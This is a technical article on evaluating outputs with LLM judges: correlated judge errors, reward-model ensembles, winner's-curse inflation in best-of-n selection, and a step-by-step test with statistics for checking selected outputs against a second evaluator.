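Three studies from 2026 examined LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of judge and prompt to check labels for products sold online. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two answers.

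| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from 7 families, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of judge and prompt, product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 open-weight models with 2 prompts each, pairs of answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, pairs of answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine judges in Kohli's study agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The panel's majority vote also did not clearly beat its best single judge, scoring 72.0% against 71.8% on one dataset, 77.7% against 84.2% on another, and 88.7% against 91.2% on a third. Kohli identified the best judge from the same results, which slightly inflates its score, but with 1,000 items per dataset that can't explain a 6.5-point lead.

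*SynthAVE* reports the opposite, that its panel outperformed every individual judge. Both results can be true, because a majority vote helps most when the judges are about equally good. If one judge is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it when it is right.

Evidence is also mixed on whether a judge from another model family is more independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading commercial models, with a correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. The commercial models' errors were much less correlated with those of the weaker open-weight models (0.07).

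A panel with more independent judges is not necessarily more accurate. Adding five weaker judges to six commercial ones doubled the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised its majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 93.3% accurate.

Mistakes in the reference labels can make judges look less independent than they are. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong, and each judge independently makes mistakes on 4% of pairs. The judges will appear about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46, even though their real mistakes are uncorrelated. This could explain much of the 0.56 correlation for the three commercial judges, which were 91–93% accurate. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on their ten-judge panel and found little change, but those judges were right only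 63% of the time, so wrong labels would account for a much smaller part of their apparent errors. Kohli's labels come from the majority of 100 people, who were often divided, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings that the majority didn't choose.

Overlapping errors also affect significance tests. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. Treating each vote as a separate observation gave a statistically significant z-score of 2.03, but treating each pair as one observation gave a z-score of 1.52, which is not significant. The conclusion changed in the same way in 28% of the samples they drew from one of their datasets.

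Weak judges can still be worth keeping if the developer has labelled examples. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Yanran Li, 2026) used labels to learn how much to trust each judge, then estimated the probability that one answer was better than another. Keeping every judge generally gave better estimates than keeping only the most accurate ones. A weak judge's disagreement can mark a doubtful case, and a judge that is usually wrong is informative once its votes are reversed. The method's theory assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the right answer. The method also aims to estimate confidence, and when judges were not adjusted for how far they could be trusted, dropping weak ones sometimes improved accuracy.

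### Earlier work on ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated OpenAI's gold-model experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one. All five had the same training data and differed only in random choices made during training.

Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 3, while four give another answer a 5 and the fifth gives it a 0. Selecting by the average score picks the second answer, while selecting by the lowest score picks the first. Coste and colleagues tested both rules, and a third that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. In pools of up to 12,500 answers, true quality, as measured by the gold model, did not fall with either the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty. It did fall with the average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

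In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) also found that ensembles helped, especially when the members differed from the start of pretraining. But the ensembles still rewarded some bad outputs because all their members made similar errors.

The two findings are compatible. Combining models removes errors that come from the luck of one training run, but not errors that all the models learned. The experiment by Coste and colleagues could miss some of those shared errors, because the gold model that measured quality also supplied the training labels. If the gold model overrated long answers, for example, the proxies would learn to do the same, and the long answers they chose would score well on the test.

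### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that making the judge write its own answer before using the candidate's worked better than adding judges. On 128 GSM8K questions, a judge told only to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced by training. Requiring it to state its own answer first, and accepting the candidate only if the two matched, cut this to 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate throughout.

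The method works because a wrong candidate can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the share of those questions that the judge gets wrong, which was about 7% here. Under the instruction to recompute, the false-positive rate was 71.9%, far above this limit, which suggests that seeing the candidate influenced the judge's own working.

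More room to reason may also have helped the judge that solved the problem itself. In the version with a Gemma writer, that judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and had reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. The experiments don't fully separate the benefit of answering first from the benefit of thinking for longer.

Best-of-n selection among programs gave less impressive results. Zhou had the judges either sketch a solution first or write a complete program. The table shows the gap with 16 candidates.

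| Judge | Ordinary scoring | Sketches a solution first | Writes a program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 | 0.197 |

When the 8B judge sketched a solution first, the gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227. The gap for a single program fell to zero, so the remaining inflation appeared only when the judge had several programs to choose from.

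The gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7B judge. That judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and it had also written the candidates, so it was likely to repeat their mistakes and accept wrong answers that matched its own. This method helps only if the judge can solve the task.

The method also needs an answer that software can compare reliably. Two correct solutions to a GSM8K problem end in the same number, but two correct programs may look different, so the judge still has to decide whether they agree. That is probably why the method worked less well for code. Running both programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs might help. A good essay or piece of advice may differ from the judge's own version in many acceptable ways, so a mismatch is weak evidence that the candidate is bad. Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work.

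If the judge can solve 93% of the questions, a developer may be better off using its answers directly. The method makes more sense when the judge's answer can't replace the candidate, for example when the candidate also contains an explanation the user needs.

### Results that held up under a different judge

Other studies from 2026 found that their results held under a different judge. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic method to improve the prompts of an agent that writes cited reports. The agent and the judges were all OpenAI models. On 12 tasks, the improved prompts raised the score by 0.069 under those judges and by 0.129 under Claude Opus 4.8. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger under Claude, but there was no sign that it depended on the OpenAI judges.

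One of the researchers also labelled 48 claim-citation pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Claude agreed with these labels 91.1% of the time on whether a source was relevant, and the OpenAI judge agreed 77.8% of the time. Each judge agreed with the labels 80.0% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

Bojie Li (2026) ran a larger check in *User as Code*, which compares seven ways for AI agents to remember facts about their users. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the answers and judged them, so Li had Claude Opus 4.7 judge all 7,700 answers again. Claude's scores were up to 6 percentage points lower, but it ranked the seven systems in the same order on both benchmarks. Cohen's kappa between the two judges ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

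In *VoxMem*, Sethu, Holden and colleagues (2026) found a kappa of 0.95 between Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna when they judged answers about recorded conversations. Each judge read the correct answer alongside the response and only had to decide whether they matched. The scoring by Lumer and colleagues also relied partly on outside information, because an incorrect answer reduced the whole score to zero. Zhou's judges had no such information, which is a likely reason they were so much easier to mislead.

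These studies also compared prompts or whole systems over many tasks, where a judge's errors on individual answers tend to cancel out. None of them picked single outputs from a pool by a judge's score, so they can't show whether another judge would also rate outputs picked that way highly.

The study by Lumer and colleagues comes closest, because its method kept the best of seven prompt versions. The winning version improved the score by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose it, but by 0.079 on 500 new tasks scored by the same judges. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to choosing on a small sample with noisy judges.

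## How to test whether selected outputs hold up

A developer can find out whether another evaluator also prefers the selected outputs by running a small experiment:

1. Write down the selector, including its instructions and model version, along with the number of candidates n and the tie-break rule.
2. Generate n candidates for each prompt, and save all of them with their scores.
3. For each prompt, take the winner and a candidate drawn at random from the same pool.
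4. Give both to the second evaluator in shuffled order, without the selector's scores or any sign of which one won.
5. Subtract the random candidate's score from the winner's. Report the average difference, the retained share and a 95% interval calculated over prompts.

Saving the losing candidates matters because software often logs only the winner, and then nobody can run the test later.

The random draw has to be from all n candidates, including the winner. If it picks the winner, the developer records a difference of zero. Drawing only from the losers would multiply the measured gain by n/(n − 1), overstating it by a third with 4 candidates and by 7% with 16.

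To calculate the retained share, the developer should average the leads over all prompts before dividing. Averaging a separate ratio for each prompt doesn't work, because a tied pool can have a lead of zero under the selector.

The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Ten readings of the same pair still count as one prompt. For the retained share, the developer can bootstrap a 95% interval by drawing prompts at random with replacement, recalculating the ratio, and repeating this thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the ratios.

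### What the random candidate controls for

A random candidate from the same pool answers the same prompt as the winner and is scored just as harshly. Subtracting its score from the winner's therefore removes any general difference in how harshly the two evaluators score.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, make a similar point about comparing models. A judge ranks models correctly if its average error is the same for all of them, but the ranking can change if the error varies between models. They used Llama-3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which it is 79% accurate. The resulting ranking of the top ten models differed greatly from the true one.

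The control has the same limit. It removes errors that affect the winner and the random candidate equally, but not errors shared by both evaluators that helped the winner get chosen.

A second evaluator can also penalize real improvements. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions when the judge's own answers serve as the key and the systems being graded are right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge is right on 84 of 100 questions. A system that gets those 84 and 6 others right agrees with the judge on 94 questions, because both give the same wrong answer to the remaining 10. A better system that gets the same 84 and 11 others right agrees with the judge on only 89. If selection corrects mistakes that the second evaluator also makes, the selected outputs can therefore score lower even though they are better.

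A judge can have such problems even when its overall agreement with true labels is high. One that agrees 85% of the time can still have an average score up to 15 percentage points too high or too low.

### Noise and ceilings in the second evaluator

Random error in the second evaluator's scores widens the interval but doesn't change the expected difference, so a noisy evaluator is usable with enough prompts to average out the error.

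Pass-or-fail verdicts are different, because random mistakes make the difference smaller. Suppose an evaluator accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 50% of random candidates and 60% of winners are correct, it accepts 55% of the random candidates and 60% of the winners. The true gain is 10 points, but the measured gain is only 5. In general, the true difference shrinks by a factor of

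share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

which is 0.5 here. This assumes that the evaluator is equally good at judging winners and random candidates. If the winners' mistakes are harder to detect, the measured gain can be too large instead.

A ceiling on the second evaluator's scores can hide both gains and losses. If the evaluator gives full marks to 95% of random candidates, it can't show much improvement, however good the winners are. It may also give full marks to a winner with a subtle error, the same score as a correct answer. Developers should report how often winners and random candidates get the top score. If both nearly always do, a difference near zero is weak evidence that they are equally good, and a harder rubric or a direct comparison may be more informative.

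### How many prompts the test needs

For a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences. To detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, the test needs about 126 prompts. It needs about 32 for a difference of 0.5 and 785 for a difference of 0.1.

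Suppose the developer wants to detect a gain of 2 points and the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 8. With a d of 0.25, the test needs 126 prompts and 252 readings. If half of the variance comes from noise in the second evaluator, reading each output twice and averaging would reduce the prompts needed to 95 but increase the readings to 380. Using more prompts is usually better unless prompts are scarce or candidates take a lot of compute to generate.

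Tests that return only pass or fail often need more prompts. If the winner and the random candidate get different results on 30% of prompts, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes about 930 prompts.

A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that selection is useless, because the confidence interval may still include a gain large enough to matter. The developer should therefore report the interval.

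### Adding a few human readings to many automatic ones

People are often the preferred second evaluator but are too expensive to read hundreds of pairs. A developer can have people read a small sample, have an LLM judge read the same sample and many more prompts, and combine the results:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge average on the other prompts − judge average on the sample)

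Each average is the winner's lead over a random candidate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's differences follow the human ones. Suppose people give the winners a lead of 0.30 points on the sample, while the judge gives them 4 points on the sample and 5 on the other prompts. With λ at 0.05, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.05 × (5 − 4) = 0.35. The judge's average bias cancels out because it affects both of the judge's averages.

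With the best λ, and however many automatic readings the developer adds, the human readings are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic differences. A correlation of 0.3 makes 100 human readings worth at most 110, and a correlation of 0.6 makes them worth at most 156.

Dorner and colleagues studied how much automatic labels can reduce the need for true labels when estimating a whole model's pass-or-fail score. They proved that if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested model answers correctly, automatic labels can at best halve the number of true labels needed. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Automatic labels can therefore reduce the amount of human labeling in a test, but they don't replace it.

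### Estimating the result for every smaller pool

A developer can also use one large pool to measure how quality changes with the number of candidates. With N candidates per prompt, the developer could draw n of them at random, pick the winner and repeat this many times. A formula from OpenAI's WebGPT work, explained in OpenAI's 2022 post on best-of-n selection, directly gives the average over every possible pool of n.

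The developer ranks the N candidates by the selector's score, with rank 1 the lowest. The candidate at rank i wins a smaller pool only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Its weight is therefore

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying the second evaluator's scores by these weights and adding them up gives the expected score of the winner from a pool of n.

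With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. From lowest-ranked to highest, the candidates win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of them, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

The four news summaries from the first example show how this works. The selector ranked them D, A, C, B from lowest to highest, and the second reader gave them 70, 80, 86 and 84. For pools of two, the expected score under the second reader is

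0 × 70 + 1/6 × 80 + 2/6 × 86 + 3/6 × 84 = 84.0

The table gives the results for all four pool sizes.

| Pool size | Selector's score for the winner | Second reader's score for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 89.3 | 84.5 |
| 4 | 91.0 | 84.0 |

The selector's score keeps rising as candidates are added, while the second reader's score peaks at three. One article is too little evidence to draw any conclusion from this peak, but averaging the same calculation over many prompts can show where adding candidates stops helping.

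If the selector gives some candidates the same score and ties are broken at random, the tied candidates share the weights of their ranks equally. In pools of two, a tie between the top two candidates would give each a weight of 5/12.

The method requires the second evaluator to read nearly the whole pool, which for 200 prompts with 16 candidates each means up to 3,200 readings instead of 400. The estimates also become less precise as n approaches N because they depend on fewer candidates, with only one per prompt counting at n = N. However, reading the whole pool lets the developer compare the winner with the pool's average, which is less noisy than a single random candidate.

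Reward models take little enough compute for the method to be used on a large scale. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They ranked the responses with a 70-million-parameter proxy model and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. As in OpenAI's gold-model experiment, the proxy score kept rising with n while the gold score eventually fell.

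### Swapping the evaluators

A developer with two evaluators, A and B, can select outputs with A and score them with B, then select from the same candidate pools with B and score those outputs with A. This shows whether the selected outputs do poorly under the other evaluator in both directions or only in one.

In the jointly normal model, the two directions give the same result once the developer adjusts for the judges' different score ranges by dividing the lead that B gives A's winners by the lead that B gives its own winners. This ratio equals the within-prompt correlation between the judges, as does the ratio with A and B swapped.

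A large difference between the two ratios could come from a ceiling on one judge's scale, or from a judge that occasionally overrates an output by a lot. But a perfectly reliable judge and a very noisy one would give equal ratios if their scores were jointly normal. Developers therefore need a reference label to tell which judge is closer to the truth, because swapping the judges' roles can't show this.

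### Splitting the data

Besides choosing individual outputs, developers often try several selectors, instructions or pool sizes and keep the one whose winners score best. The score used to make this choice is inflated too, even if it came from a second evaluator.

The usual protection is to choose the setting on half of the prompts and measure it on the other half. The developer can then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every prompt contributes to the measurement. If the best setting differs between the halves, the average describes the procedure for choosing a setting rather than any single setting.

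All candidates for a prompt should stay in the same half. Otherwise, a setting could appear to hold up in the second half only because it suits prompts that are in both.

The tests for a single prompt can also be split. A developer with 20 unit tests for a programming problem can use 10 to choose a program and the other 10 to check it. But if the tests resemble each other, a program that exploits a gap in the first 10 may also pass the rest. Splitting corrects for scores inflated by luck on particular prompts or tests, but not for errors that both halves share.

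### When the second evaluator becomes a selector

Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a selector's instructions, checks each on 126 prompts and keeps the version whose chosen outputs score highest under judge B. Judge B is then part of the selection process. If all ten versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best result will be too high by about 0.14 standard deviations, more than half the smallest difference the test can reliably detect (0.25 standard deviations). The inflation would be smaller if the developer used the same prompts for every version.

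Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly repeated checks on the same data can mislead. They created 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of −1 or 1. They put half in a training set and half in a *holdout*, which is data set aside to check a finished model. Since the attributes had nothing to do with the labels, no model could be right more than 50% of the time on new data.

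The analyst in the experiment looked for attributes that correlated with the label. An attribute qualified if its correlation had the same sign in the training set and the holdout and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. A model then gave an equal vote to each of the 500 qualifying attributes with the strongest training correlations. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

By luck alone, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes should qualify. Each points toward the correct holdout label by about 0.015 standard deviations on average. Across 500 attributes, these add up to 7.6, with a random spread of 22.4. A bell curve with that average and spread is above zero 63% of the time, which explains the result. The holdout had been used to choose the attributes, so it was no longer an independent check of the model built from them.

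Dwork and colleagues developed an algorithm called Thresholdout to make a holdout set reusable. The analyst submits something to measure, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its value on the training and holdout sets. If the difference is below a threshold, with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training value. Otherwise it returns the holdout value with noise and uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning values.

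In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the holdout, but the accuracy it reported could be wrong by up to about 4 percentage points, which was the threshold used. When 20 of the attributes had a real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good model. The experiment used less protective settings than the proof requires, so it is evidence that the method can work in practice, but not that those settings are always safe.

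A simpler approach is to limit how much each check reveals. If a developer has received k yes-or-no answers, the chance that the next check misleads them is at most 2^k times the chance on fresh data. After ten answers, a chance of one in a million becomes at most about one in a thousand. A score with three decimal places reveals roughly as much as ten yes-or-no answers, so the developer can reuse the test prompts for more checks by asking only whether a setting passed a fixed mark.

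These methods protect against overfitting to a particular set of prompts, but they don't stop a developer from adapting the system to judge B's preferences. If B gives long answers higher scores, settings that produce them will score better even when every check uses new prompts. Addressing this requires a new evaluator, so it is sensible to keep one out of development entirely and use it once at the end.

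### Correcting a score after selection

The simplest correction multiplies a new winner's lead over its pool's average by the retained share from an earlier test. If that share is 0.4 and the winner leads by 12 points under the selector, the best estimate of its lead under the second evaluator is 4.8 points. This works on average if the new prompts and candidates resemble those in the test, though individual winners will vary. When the same judge has scored every candidate twice, the within-prompt correlation between the two sets of scores gives a similar correction for noise, but not for the judge's lasting preferences.

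In May 2026, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* introduced SIREN, a more elaborate correction for *adaptive benchmarking*, where developers use test questions to search for better prompts or programs. SIREN starts after the search has ended with a shortlist of candidates, and it requires separate questions not used in the search.

SIREN splits these questions at random into two halves. It uses scores on the first half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores, then uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the second half. It repeats this with ten random splits and takes the mean. It calculates a confidence interval by randomly changing how much each question counts, including when setting the weights.

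The method's guarantees assume a fixed shortlist and a large number of questions sampled independently from the task. They also require the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so they don't directly cover a rule that always picks the top scorer. In a simulation with two candidates of similar quality, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time under a top-scorer rule. With smooth weights, they did so between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. When the winner changes easily from one split to another, the ordinary calculation doesn't account for all of the resulting uncertainty.

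The researchers also tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. The table shows how many percentage points the reported accuracy was from a common reference value.

| Questions and search method | Highest score on the shortlist | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
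| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

These results make SIREN look much better than it is. The reference is the accuracy expected from SIREN's own weighting rule, and in this test the rule hardly distinguished between candidates. If two candidates had accuracies of 40% and 30%, the rule would give them weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, and a top candidate that really is better will score above the reference even without a winner's curse.

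*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* also compares each method's estimate with its target value on fresh data. The highest score was off by 0.22 percentage points on average, and SIREN's estimate by 0.24. Both methods correctly identified whether the tuned system was better than the default in 165 of 176 cases. SIREN may be useful for calculating uncertainty when its assumptions hold, but this test doesn't show that its estimates are more accurate.

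In the basic test of best-of-n selection, the ordinary confidence interval over prompts is valid without a correction such as SIREN, because a fixed selector chooses separately for each prompt and doesn't use the second evaluator's score. Such corrections matter when a developer uses results from a whole set of prompts to choose one system or setting.

### A worked report

Suppose a company uses best-of-8 selection to answer customers' questions. Judge A selects the answers, and judge B, from another model family, scores all eight candidates for each of 200 prompts. Human readers score the selected answer and a random candidate for 126 prompts. The results below are invented.

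| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Selector | Judge A, scores from 0 to 100, random tie-break |
| Judge A's average score, winner and whole pool | 88.4 and 79.4 |
| Judge B's average score, winner and whole pool | 74.1 and 70.5 |
| Winner's lead under judge A | 9.0 |
| Winner's lead under judge B | 3.6 (95% interval 2.6 to 4.6) |
| Retained share | 0.40 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.51) |
| Lead under judge B with 2, 4 and 8 candidates | 1.4, 2.6 and 3.6 |
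| Full marks from judge B, winners and whole pool | 4% and 3% |
| Winner's lead under human readers, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.15 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.36) |
| Earlier uses of judge B and the human readers on this system | None |

The winners average 14.3 points lower under judge B than under judge A. Judge B scores the whole pool 8.9 points lower, so the winners' lead over the pool average shrinks by 5.4 points. Selection still helped according to judge B's scores, and there is no sign that quality peaks before eight candidates or that a scoring ceiling hides a difference.

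The human result is inconclusive. The per-prompt differences had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the company had enough prompts to reliably detect a gain of 0.3 points, but not one of 0.15. The interval also includes zero. If there was no real gain, judge B's preference for the winners would come from errors it shares with judge A.

The company would need about 500 prompts to reliably detect a gain of 0.15 points. It should set that number in advance and run a new test. If it kept adding prompts and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero, it would be more likely to get a positive result by chance.
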